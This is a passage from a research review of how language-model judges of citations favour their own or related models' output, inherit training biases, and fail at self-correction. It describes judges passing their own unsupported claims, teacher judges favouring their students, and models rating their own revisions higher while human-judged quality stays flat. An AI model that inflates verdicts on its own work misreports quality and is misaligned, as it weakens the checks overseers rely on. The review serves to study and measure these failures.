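On the medical task, self-preference was large enough to affect a leaderboard. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more out of 100 than its general strictness would predict, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points more. A majority vote of five models, rather than doctors, decided whether an answer met each criterion, so GPT-5 may sometimes have been right when the majority was wrong. Differences in difficulty explain little of this result. On the 8,794 criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer as Claude's.

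On the instruction task, self-preference was much stronger when Pombal and colleagues had judges compare two outputs than when they had them judge each output alone. Citation judges usually assess one claim at a time, so the pairwise results in earlier sections probably overstate their bias.

### Choosing which passage to rely on

A model could also favour its own writing when that writing is the source, which matters because more and more web pages contain text by language models. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B on questions from two collections of real searches, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Each question came with two passages, and the model had to answer from one of them. People wrote some of the passages, and others were the models' own rewrites of those. The researchers also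 made versions of each passage with a false answer in place of the true one.

Two of their results together make a neat test. In one condition the human passage had the true answer and the model's own had a false one, and in the other they switched the two. A model that favoured its own writing would choose the truth more often when the truth was in its own passage. The models chose it about equally often:

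| Model and questions | Truth in the human passage | Truth in the model's own passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 2, MS MARCO | 67.3% | 68.0% |

When two passages were both true or both false, their order affected the choice more than who wrote them did. GPT-3.5 picked the first passage 72% to 75% of the time.

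Self-preference did appear when both passages were false. The models chose their own passage 63% to 68% of the time on Natural Questions, but showed no consistent preference on MS MARCO. The models had invented the false answers themselves, so each may have found its own more plausible. A citation judge faces a similar situation when its source doesn't settle the question and it relies on what sounds right.

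The wording of the task also affected self-preference. When Chen, Jin and colleagues asked for a general quality score from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5 rated its own passages 0.13 points above human ones on both collections. When they asked how well a passage answered a given question, the gap shrank to 0.07 points on one collection and 0.02 on the other, and neither gap was significant. By contrast, Llama 2's preference for its own passages over human ones grew from 0.24 to 0.56 points on Natural Questions. But it also rated GPT-3.5's passages 0.44 points above the human ones, so most of this was a preference for model-written text in general.

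These models are old, and choosing a source is a different task from checking a citation. But the experiment varies authorship and truth separately, which isn't possible with the leaderboards.

### Why the results differ

Some of the differences come from how much the judge has to decide for itself. *Caesar* (Liang, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes an agent that explores the web and writes reports meant to be creative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro judged reports by Caesar and six other systems without a reference to check against, giving up to 10 points each for novelty, usefulness and surprise. The Gemini judge scored full reports from its own family 1.35 points higher than the other judges did, and the Claude judge scored its family's reports 0.98 points higher.

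These gaps are rough because there were only five tasks. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how strict each judge was, and strictness can hide a bias. The published averages imply that the GPT-5.2 judge gave every system a lower total than the other two judges did. Its totals were lower by an average of 0.9 points out of 30 for the three systems that ran on GPT-5.2, including Caesar, and by 2.9 for the four that ran on Gemini or Claude. GPT-5.2 may therefore have favoured its own family while looking strict, although the other judges' generosity towards their own families would produce some of the same pattern. Without the GPT-5.2 judge, Caesar's lead over Gemini's research agent fell from 3.2 points to 1.7.

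A judge has less to decide when it is given a reference answer. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions from each of three collections, then had all three models judge every answer against the correct one. The model that wrote an answer had one of the three votes on it, but the majority never passed more answers than human graders did. For Llama's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judges passed 48% and people passed 55%. This is only weak evidence against self-preference, because the other two judges could outvote a biased one, but it does show that the models' votes on their own answers didn't inflate the final scores.

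A reference helps only if the judge can use it. In *OPOR-Bench* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 graded reports about disasters and other crises, including some they had written themselves. On the parts they could check against reference data or social media posts, GPT-4o's scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.72 to 0.85. On the reports' recommendations, which had no reference, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.52, though the experts also agreed less with each other there. DeepSeek-V3 had the same material, but its correlation with the experts was never above 0.19 on the parts that relied on social media posts.

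The difficulty of the check probably matters more than whether the criterion is objective. A judge can find a comma by reading the text, but to predict whether a program passes a test, it has to trace the program's execution. Citation checks also vary in difficulty. If a claim and its source give different dates, the judge has little room for favouritism. If a claim combines findings from several paragraphs, the judge has to repeat some of the generator's reasoning, and a model that made a mistake while writing may make it again while checking. Self-preference in citation checking is therefore likely to be concentrated in claims that require inference.

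Results for whole answers don't translate directly to single claims either. Suppose a judge accepts 50% of its own unsupported claims and 30% of another model's, and judges each claim independently. If an answer has two unsupported claims, the judge will accept both claims 25% of the time when the answer is its own and 9% of the time when it is the other model's. The gap is then 16 points instead of 20, but the ratio grows from 1.7 to 2.8. False rejections also add up, so a judge that wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims will fail about a third of fully supported 20-claim answers. The 2-point difference in FACTS Grounding could therefore correspond to a larger or smaller bias per citation.

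### What a small bias does to a ranking

Under the pass-rate formula given earlier, a system's score includes both the good citations the judge passes and the bad ones it wrongly accepts. Suppose that 80% of each of two systems' citations are supported, and that the judge rejects 10% of the good citations from both systems but accepts 50% of the bad citations from its own model and 30% from the other.

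- Own model: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 82%
- Other model: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 78%

Suppose a judge passes 90% of supported citations, 50% of unsupported citations from its own model and 30% of unsupported citations from another model. If 80% of each model's citations are supported, the judge's own model has a pass rate of 82% and the other model has 78%. This 4-point bias can hide a larger difference in quality. If only 70% of the own model's citations were supported, its pass rate would be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 78%, the same as the other model's. A lenient judge makes real differences look smaller because it also passes many unsupported citations.

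The unearned lead also grows with the share of unsupported citations, because it equals that share multiplied by the difference in false acceptance rates. With the same judge, the lead would be 1 point if 95% of both systems' citations were supported, and 16 points if only 20% were. So self-preference distorts rankings most when systems cite badly, as many did on the long research reports described earlier.

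The 2-point self-preference in FACTS Grounding could come from judges accepting more of their own bad answers or rejecting fewer of their own good ones. If we assume that about 15% of answers were ungrounded, the first explanation alone would require judges to accept their own bad answers about 13 points more often than other models' (0.02 / 0.15). The second alone would require them to accept their own good answers only 2.4 points more often (0.02 / 0.85). The published scores are consistent with both explanations, but only the first would make a model much worse at catching its own errors.

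Differences in strictness between judges can be far larger than self-preference. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, the three judges passed between 75% and 90% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers. Their error rates on about 400 answers that people had labelled make it possible to estimate the true share with the same formula:

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Pass rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro | Estimated true share |
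|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 90.0% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 83.6% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 74.6% | 84% |

The spread between judges shrinks from 15 points to about 4. The Gemini judge's high score for its own answers is therefore weak evidence of favouritism, because that judge is lenient with all answers. The false acceptance rates come from only about 60 bad answers, so the remaining 4 points could easily be noise.

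A developer can detect self-preference more easily by comparing false acceptance rates than by comparing pass rates. In the example with two equally good systems, 500 citations from each would give a 4-point difference in pass rates with a margin of error of about 5 points, which is too uncertain to interpret. About 100 of each system's citations would be bad. If people labelled the citations to identify the bad ones, the developer could compare false acceptance rates of 50% and 30%, a 20-point difference with a margin of error of about 13 points.

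## How biases from training data reach the verdict

GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B were lenient when judging each other's failed programs, probably because they shared the same misreadings. Such tendencies come from training, so models with similar training can share them.

Training can lead a citation judge to a wrong verdict in several ways. The judge may rely on facts it learned in training instead of the source, and it also picks up leanings towards certain authors and papers. Developers may also train a judge and a generator on the same model's answers, or train one judge on another's verdicts. Only some of the evidence on these problems comes from work on citations.

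### Passing a true claim that the source doesn't make

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested whether models rely on the premise when deciding if it implies a hypothesis. The researchers replaced each premise with a random one, so the right answer was always no. Models still answered yes more often when they judged the hypothesis itself to be true, a tendency researchers call attestation bias.

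*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) looked for a similar problem in legal citations. The study gave seven models 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, each with the full text of the decision. The models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it didn't contain. Llama 3.3 70B was much more lenient about absent claims than about contradicted ones, accepting 48.8% and 4.4% of them respectively.

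One claim that was absent from its cited source described a case as an appeal "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of section 600 (2) (a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law. That section does cover leaving the scene, so the claim is true, but a reader has to know the statute to tell. Models often passed the claim anyway.

Memory probably explains only part of the gap between absent and contradicted claims. A judge needs only one passage to find a contradiction, but it has to check the whole decision to establish that something is missing. Demir and Canbaz's evidence for memory comes from reading the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong, and some of those errors came from very small changes in wording rather than from memory.

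Generators also rely on memory when they post-rationalize. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave six small and medium-sized models questions along with five retrieved passages, then replaced a fact in the passages, often a date, with a false one and asked again. A model that still gave the original answer had relied on memory. Of the claims they could test, this happened for 1.2% with the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 15.7% with Llama 3.1 8B. The rates depend on the size of the change. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 8.2% when the false date was 18 to 40 years off and 4.6% when it was 2 to 5 years off.

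The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these remembered claims, although the passages now gave a different answer. An entailment classifier should have flagged these claims, but it couldn't distinguish them from claims that the models had taken from the passages. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it gave the remembered claims a higher average support score than those taken from the passages (0.33 against 0.21), even though none of the cited passages contained the remembered value.

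Abbas and colleagues say this happens because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That may be true of unaltered pages, but these passages had been changed to contradict the answer, so the classifier must have missed the conflict. The classifier might have relied on its own memory or been bad at comparing dates. Chat models may be better judges, but the study didn't test them.

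### Failing a faithful claim that the judge believes is false

Memory can also make a judge too strict. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a passage that researchers had rewritten to contain absurd advice on toothache, such as applying motor oil to the tooth. Asked whether you can treat a toothache at home, a model was expected to follow the passage and answer yes. It repeated the passage faithfully, but GPT-4o marked its answer as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. A citation judge that reasoned this way would fail a citation that accurately reported what a bad page said.

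On 50 answers, GPT-4o's kappa with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. The sample is small, and Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the disagreements involved memory.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran a much larger test on question answering. Each of 13 judges saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, either a random one of the same type or a plausible one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the judges lost on SciQ:

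| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Half of the candidate answers matched the new reference and half didn't, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. GPT-4o scored close to that. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 36.2%, so it must have accepted at least 27% of the answers that contradicted the reference. Memory can therefore raise a judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates at the same time.

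Lee and colleagues also ran a control in which the new reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question. Accuracy hardly changed in this control, so the judges could do the task and failed mainly when the reference contradicted their own answers. They were less accurate when the new reference named a famous person or when the question concerned a fact that never changes.

Instructions helped only partly. With random replacements, a more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Citation judges often get similar instructions. For example, the prompt from *Verifiable by Construction* forbids using outside knowledge.

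These results should apply less strongly to citations. A random replacement can be absurd, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper, and the reference comes with no explanation. A cited page is usually plausible and gives some context, so the second column of the table is the better guide. GPT-5's small losses also suggest that newer judges are less affected. But Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when it answered questions from passages that implausibly contradicted what it had learned in training. Answering a question is a different task from grading an answer, which may explain some of the difference.

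A judge can agree well with people overall and still have a milder bias of this kind. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), models turned lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true and others contained false facts. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, scored how faithful the sentences were to the lists, from 1 to 5. On 648 sentences that people also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by an average of 0.35 points when the facts were true and 0.16 when they were false.

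That difference of 0.19 points is about four times the 0.05-point drop in faithfulness that Kimi measured when the writers worked from false facts. Someone who relied on the judge alone could therefore mistake its bias for a fault in the writers. It isn't clear that memory caused the bias, though. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the judges to identify false sentences, the judges often couldn't, and they didn't mark down the sentences they labelled false more than people did.

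### Preferences about who is speaking

A judge may also react to who wrote the source. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested this on citations, but with generators, not judges. Three models answered questions from sets of retrieved documents in which only one contained the answer, and had to cite what they used. The researchers labelled each document as the work of a human or a language model, then swapped the labels. The table shows the average share of citations that went to the right document, on questions from Natural Questions where a person had written that document:

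| Generator | Right document labelled human, others AI | Right document labelled AI, others human |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 | 66.1% | 60.3% |

All three models cited the right document more reliably when it was labeled as human-written. This held both when people had written every document and when every document was an AI rewrite, so the label mattered whatever the style of the text. A simple preference for machine-written text would produce the opposite result. Abolghasemi and colleagues didn't trace the preference for the human label to anything in training, because doing so would require access to the models' training data.

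A judge with the same preference could treat identical evidence differently depending on who appears to have written it. Suppose a claim is that a vaccine prevents infection, but the cited page says only that it prevents severe illness. The judge might pass the claim when the page has a doctor's byline and fail it when the page is labelled as an AI-generated summary. Nobody seems to have tested this with citation judges.

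*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models agreed with statements when the stated author varied. On political topics, the ratings changed depending on whether the supposed author was from China, the United States or France. In one comparison, DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 2 agreed more when no source was given, and Grok 2 agreed less with statements attributed to itself. As in the medical study, naming a model as the author didn't make it more generous to itself. But such preferences can influence agreement with a statement more easily than a comparison of a claim with a page.

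### A preference for well-known papers

Models also strongly favour highly cited papers and prestigious venues when they write reference lists, according to the summary of a 2025 study by Algaba and colleagues in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025). *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined ten models. Among the references that the researchers confirmed to be real, the median paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in the four fields they studied had 50 to 100.

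Algaba and colleagues also found that models preferred recent papers, whereas *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that six models cited older papers than people did. The tasks differed. Algaba and colleagues studied whole reference lists, while Liu and colleagues had models replace single citation sentences in published papers. Both studies found a preference for popular papers.

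All of this concerns what generators choose to cite. The same bias could affect a judge's verdict through what the judge remembers, because many other texts repeat what a famous paper is supposed to have shown. Suppose an answer credits a famous paper with a result that a later, little-known paper reported. The generator may have made this mistake because the famous paper often comes up in discussions of the topic. A judge that learned the same association might accept the citation, especially if it sees only the abstract. The stronger effect of famous names in Lee and colleagues' test makes this plausible, but no study here measured how a judge's error rate varies with the fame of the cited paper.

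Training may affect which sentences a model selects as needing a citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) reports that Llama 70B and DeepSeek selected sentences over 25% more often than people did when Wikipedia editors had tagged them "Citation needed". The researchers attribute this to training data. Such a bias could change recall scores in any pipeline where a model decides which sentences to check.

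### Training on another model's answers

Developers often train one model on answers written by another. If the model that wrote the answers, or a related model, later acts as the judge, it may favour the model trained on them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage* and measured it on open-ended chat.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. The teachers judged these "students" against each other in pairs. For each student, the researchers calculated

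(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers,

and took the mean for the two students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so the result for GPT-4o's student is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. By the same calculation, Gemini's student also gets 20%, and so the score for the pair is 20%.

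For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, that would mean each teacher gave its own student a win rate of about 62%. Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
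| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The second row matters most for tracing where a model came from. The preference barely weakened when the judge's answers trained one model and that model's answers trained another, so a developer who knows only which model wrote the last set of training data could miss its connection to the judge. The low figure in the last row may partly reflect weaker judges (GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro), since random verdicts would push the score towards zero.

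The judges couldn't reliably identify their students' answers, so recognition doesn't explain the effect. But a small classifier trained to tell the three groups of students apart was right 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for a good part of the effect.

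The effect on citation verdicts may be smaller, because a single cited sentence has little room for style or formatting, and Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as maths. But a student model can also learn from its teacher to overstate sources. If the teacher regularly turns "the drug was associated with fewer deaths" into "the drug reduced deaths", its students may do the same, and the teacher may then accept the stronger version as a fair paraphrase. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

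The score also can't detect a bias that both teachers share. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, it was close to zero with both types of student. This might mean that neither teacher favoured its student, but the score would also be zero if both teachers had the same preferences and therefore rated the students alike.

Chen, Wang and colleagues, who devised the DBG score, ran an experiment with the same ambiguity. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same collection of chat conversations, UltraChat, and measured how much each model favoured its own answers over the other's. The scores fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. The official chat versions of these models, which had different training data, scored 6.1 and 7.6.

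Chen, Wang and colleagues present shared training data as a way to reduce self-preference. It may do that, because a judge is less likely to prefer its own answer when the other one is similar. But that similarity is a risk for citation checking. Llama and Qwen may have become more alike as judges after this training, even though they have different names and developers. If both learned to overstate sources in the same way, each would accept the other's overstatements, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal the problem.

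### Training on another judge's verdicts

Some developers train judges on the verdicts of a stronger model. *JudgeLM* (2023), a judge for chat answers, was trained on verdicts by GPT-4. Its developers noticed that GPT-4 gave different scores and verdicts for most of the training examples when they added a reference answer to its prompt. The verdicts JudgeLM was trained to reproduce therefore depended on whether GPT-4 had used a reference or its own knowledge.

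In an invented example, a teacher model labels 100 citations, 20 of them unsupported, and passes 6 of those 20 because it treats "associated with" as equivalent to "reduced". A new judge trained on many such labels will learn to do the same. If its developers also test it on the teacher's labels, it may score 100%, even though people would find that it passes 30% of unsupported citations. Random mistakes do less damage because they have no pattern for the new judge to learn.

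Nobody appears to have directly measured how much of a teacher's bias a trained judge inherits. The closest evidence again comes from Li and colleagues, who trained students on GPT-4o's and Gemini's choices between pairs of answers, without any teacher-written answers. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for training on the teachers' own answers. Verdicts alone can therefore pass on some preferences, at least to a model that writes answers. The most relevant case for citations is *MiniCheck*, which learned partly from GPT-4's output, but Li and colleagues didn't test judges that grade the generator they learned from.

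A model's errors can also end up in the labels used to score judges. Demir and Canbaz seem to have used Gemini 3 Flash to write their legal claims, and the labels follow from their instructions to it. If the model treated a detail as missing from a decision when the text implied it, the label would be wrong, and any judge that made the same mistake would be marked correct. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of the seven judges, at 97%. That may just reflect its ability, and being from the same family as the writer was not enough to match that score, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 90%.

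### Why a related judge doesn't reveal the error

In Kochelka and colleagues' study, one list of facts dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct date, although it was told to use only the facts on the list. If the list were a cited page, it would not support that claim. A judge that had also learned the correct date in training could easily pass the claim, and both models would then have missed the citation error.

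Asking another judge helps only if that judge doesn't share the belief or habit behind the error. Suppose a generator produces 100 unsupported citations, 40 of which come from a habit that it shares with the judge. The judge passes 36 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60, or 48 in total. Now add another judge of the same lineage and accept a citation only if both judges pass it:

| Added judge | Bad citations that both judges pass |
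|---|---|
| Same lineage, with the same habit | about 38 |
| Unrelated, passing 20% of all bad citations | about 10 |

The related judge gives the same verdicts as the original on the 40 citations that come from the habit, and catches only some of the other mistakes. The two related judges would agree on about 81 of the 100 citations, although each is wrong about 48 of them.

A judge from another developer may still be related in this sense. Its training data may include the same model's answers, and almost certainly includes text about the Battle of White Mountain. Choosing a different developer therefore protects more against habits particular to one lineage than against the influence of facts that every large model has learned. This may partly explain why, in Ding and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other more than with people, although differences over what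 counts as support could have produced the same result.

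## Why asking a model to correct its own citations often fails

A chatbot user who doubts a citation can ask the model to check it, and some systems, such as OpenScholar, check and revise their own drafts automatically. Researchers call this self-correction. In most experiments, the hard part was noticing what was wrong, although that may sound easier than writing the answer.

### Detecting, locating and repairing

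To correct its own citations, a model has to detect that an answer contains an unsupported claim, then locate the claim and the faulty detail in it. It then has to repair the error by changing the claim, replacing the source or deleting the sentence.

Poor detection does harm in two ways, because the model misses bad citations and also "repairs" good ones. If an answer has B bad citations and G good ones, one round of correction changes the number of good citations by

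B × d × r − G × f × k,

where d is the share of bad citations the model flags, r is the share of those it repairs, f is the share of good citations it flags by mistake, and k is the share of those it spoils.

In an invented example, an answer has 20 bad citations and 80 good ones. The model flags 8 of the bad ones and repairs 6, but it also flags 12 good ones and spoils 6, so the answer still has 20 bad citations. Repairing all 8 of the bad citations it flagged would reduce that total by only 2. In this example, more accurate flagging would help more. If the model flagged 16 bad citations and 4 good ones, and repaired and spoiled them at the same rates as before, it would repair 12 and spoil 2, leaving 10 fewer bad citations.

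The evidence also suggests that models' main weakness is detecting errors. In their 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues concluded that models can usually improve an answer when they get reliable feedback, but struggle to produce such feedback on their own answers. Tyen and colleagues, whose work the survey cites, found that models often couldn't find a mistake in a chain of reasoning, but could correct it when told where it was.

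### Early gains and what explained them

One of the best-known early methods is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. A model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, often several times. They reported a rise from 44% to 67% on one task, which was to write a text that includes a given list of words.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that this gain from self-correction came from a weak first prompt, which described the task less fully than the revision prompt did. When they put the fuller description in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

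They also named the setting that matters most here. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer using only its own abilities, with no feedback from outside. Some earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a right answer could never turn into a wrong one. Huang and colleagues compared the two set-ups, with up to two rounds of revision:

| Model and test | First answer | Revision stops once the answer is right | Model decides for itself |
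|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Even the gains in the middle column take little skill to achieve. Each common-sense question has five options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the remaining options each time it was wrong, two more tries would have fixed half of its errors and raised its score to 87.9%. Almost the whole gain therefore comes from knowing when to stop.

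Without knowing whether its first answers were right, GPT-3.5 often abandoned correct ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options looked plausible and that being asked to review its answer encouraged the model to pick another. On school maths problems, it kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, but when it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one.

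Kamoi and colleagues looked at work published up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. They did find conditions under which correction worked:

- The answer is much easier to check than to write, for example because it splits into parts that the model can check separately.
- Reliable feedback comes from outside, such as from a program that runs the model's code.
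- Developers have trained the model to give feedback, often on more than 100,000 examples.

Citation checking can meet the first two conditions. A long answer splits into separate claim-citation pairs, and the source provides evidence from outside the model. Checking a citation against its source therefore goes beyond intrinsic self-correction, and models may do better at it than the poor results on maths suggest. But the model still has to notice when the source and the claim disagree.

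### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to see it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. For example, after the question "What is 1 + 1?", the sentence "The answer is 3" appeared either in the user's message or as the beginning of the model's own reply. The model then continued, and a judge checked whether it reached the right answer. The measure is

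blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, models were on average 64.5% less likely to recover from an error in their own reply than from the same error in a user's message. For Claude Sonnet 4, this blind spot averaged 41.4% and was largest on the easiest questions, where the model recovered from 99.7% of errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply.

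Tsui planted the errors, so the blind spot doesn't measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in normal use. In a further test, several small models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of mistakes they really had made when these were moved into the user's message. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, wherever the text appeared. For a citation checker, this suggests that presenting the answer as someone else's can help the model catch errors it can detect, but won't help with a passage it would misread again.

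Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. People prefer polished answers, so ordinary training conversations rarely show a mistake followed by a correction. In five common collections of such conversations, the typical example contained no words that often begin a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

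To test this account, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. On school maths, the model's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. A small part of the improvement in the ratio between the two accuracies therefore comes from the model getting worse at the easier task.

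Tsui shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training, by adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. On school maths, the open models' accuracy rose from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% they reached when the error was in the user's message.

But every question in this benchmark contained an error, so a model would not be penalized for always changing its answer. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, asking models to review their answers also led them to change some right answers to wrong ones. Before adding "Wait" to a citation checker, a developer would need to know how many good citations the word leads the model to reject.

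### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, have learned to review what they have written. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. Qwen3-14B can run with or without reasoning. After an error in its own reply, its average accuracy was 84% with reasoning and 12% without. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy without reasoning to 87%, which suggests that much of the difference comes from a habit of reconsidering.

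Reasoning can also reduce the opposite mistake, reporting errors in correct work. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) measured how often models did this with maths solutions that people had marked as correct. With reasoning switched on, the rate fell from 18.5% to 6.3% for one Qwen3.6 model and from 23.2% to 5.9% for another. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model makes correct work worse.

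The improvement may be smaller for citations. A reasoning model can check a maths solution by working through the problem again, and will often catch a slip that way. But if it overstated a source because it treats "associated with" as "caused", it may make the same mistake again even when it compares the claim with the page at greater length. Khullar and colleagues found a bias when a model rated its own earlier turn, and longer reasoning did not consistently reduce it.

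### Scores that rise while quality stays the same

Repeated rounds of self-correction can make a model's verdicts on its own work less reliable. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate sentences, list the errors in their own translations, and revise them over ten rounds. Each minor error lowered the score by 1 point and each major error by 5, down to a minimum of −25. The model kept a revision only if it scored the revision higher than the previous version.

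A graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba into English by each of three models, before and after the ten rounds. This table shows how far each model's score for its own work exceeded the human score:

| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one case, GPT-4 turned a sentence about four-month-old mice into one about four rats and reversed when the animals had diabetes and when they didn't. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated". The score it gave itself rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions.

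An automatic measure of fluency did improve over the rounds. This is a risk for citations, because a smoother sentence may look more convincing without being better supported. Errors also remained after five rounds of revision in a medical image study discussed in the next section.

The gap could have grown even if the models' bias toward their own work had not. The procedure kept revisions that scored well, so scoring errors in the model's favour would accumulate even if errors were random. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern when models chose the best of several translations without revising any. For the open model Mixtral, the gap was 12.4 points with a single translation and 18.5 when it chose the best of 32.

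Feedback from outside reversed the result. Xu and colleagues used a tool that compared each translation with a correct one and gave the model the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. All three models' translations then improved from round to round on an automatic quality measure. GPT-4 changed its sentence about rats to one about four-month-old mice, and the sentence's human score rose from −11 to −1. GPT-4 could therefore repair an error it had failed to detect, although a tool with access to the right answer gives better feedback than most systems could get.

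### Leniency after an earlier repair

A system that checks a list of citations in one conversation builds up a record of earlier checks and repairs. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested how such a record affects the next verdict. Three open models judged maths solutions after a conversation in which they had reviewed and repaired a different solution. Their false-alarm rates were 3.6 to 8.8 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. The rates were lower with all five wordings of the instructions.

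This effect is different from self-preference. The models hadn't written the solutions they repaired, and for two of the three it made little difference whether the prompt credited the earlier review to them or to another model. The models also became 0.3 to 1.6 points less likely to report real errors than in a conversation with no earlier exchange. Mazaheri and Mazaheri conclude that the models needed stronger grounds before they reported an error, and found no clear improvement in their ability to tell good solutions from bad ones. With reasoning switched on, the effect was about as large in proportion to the remaining false alarms.

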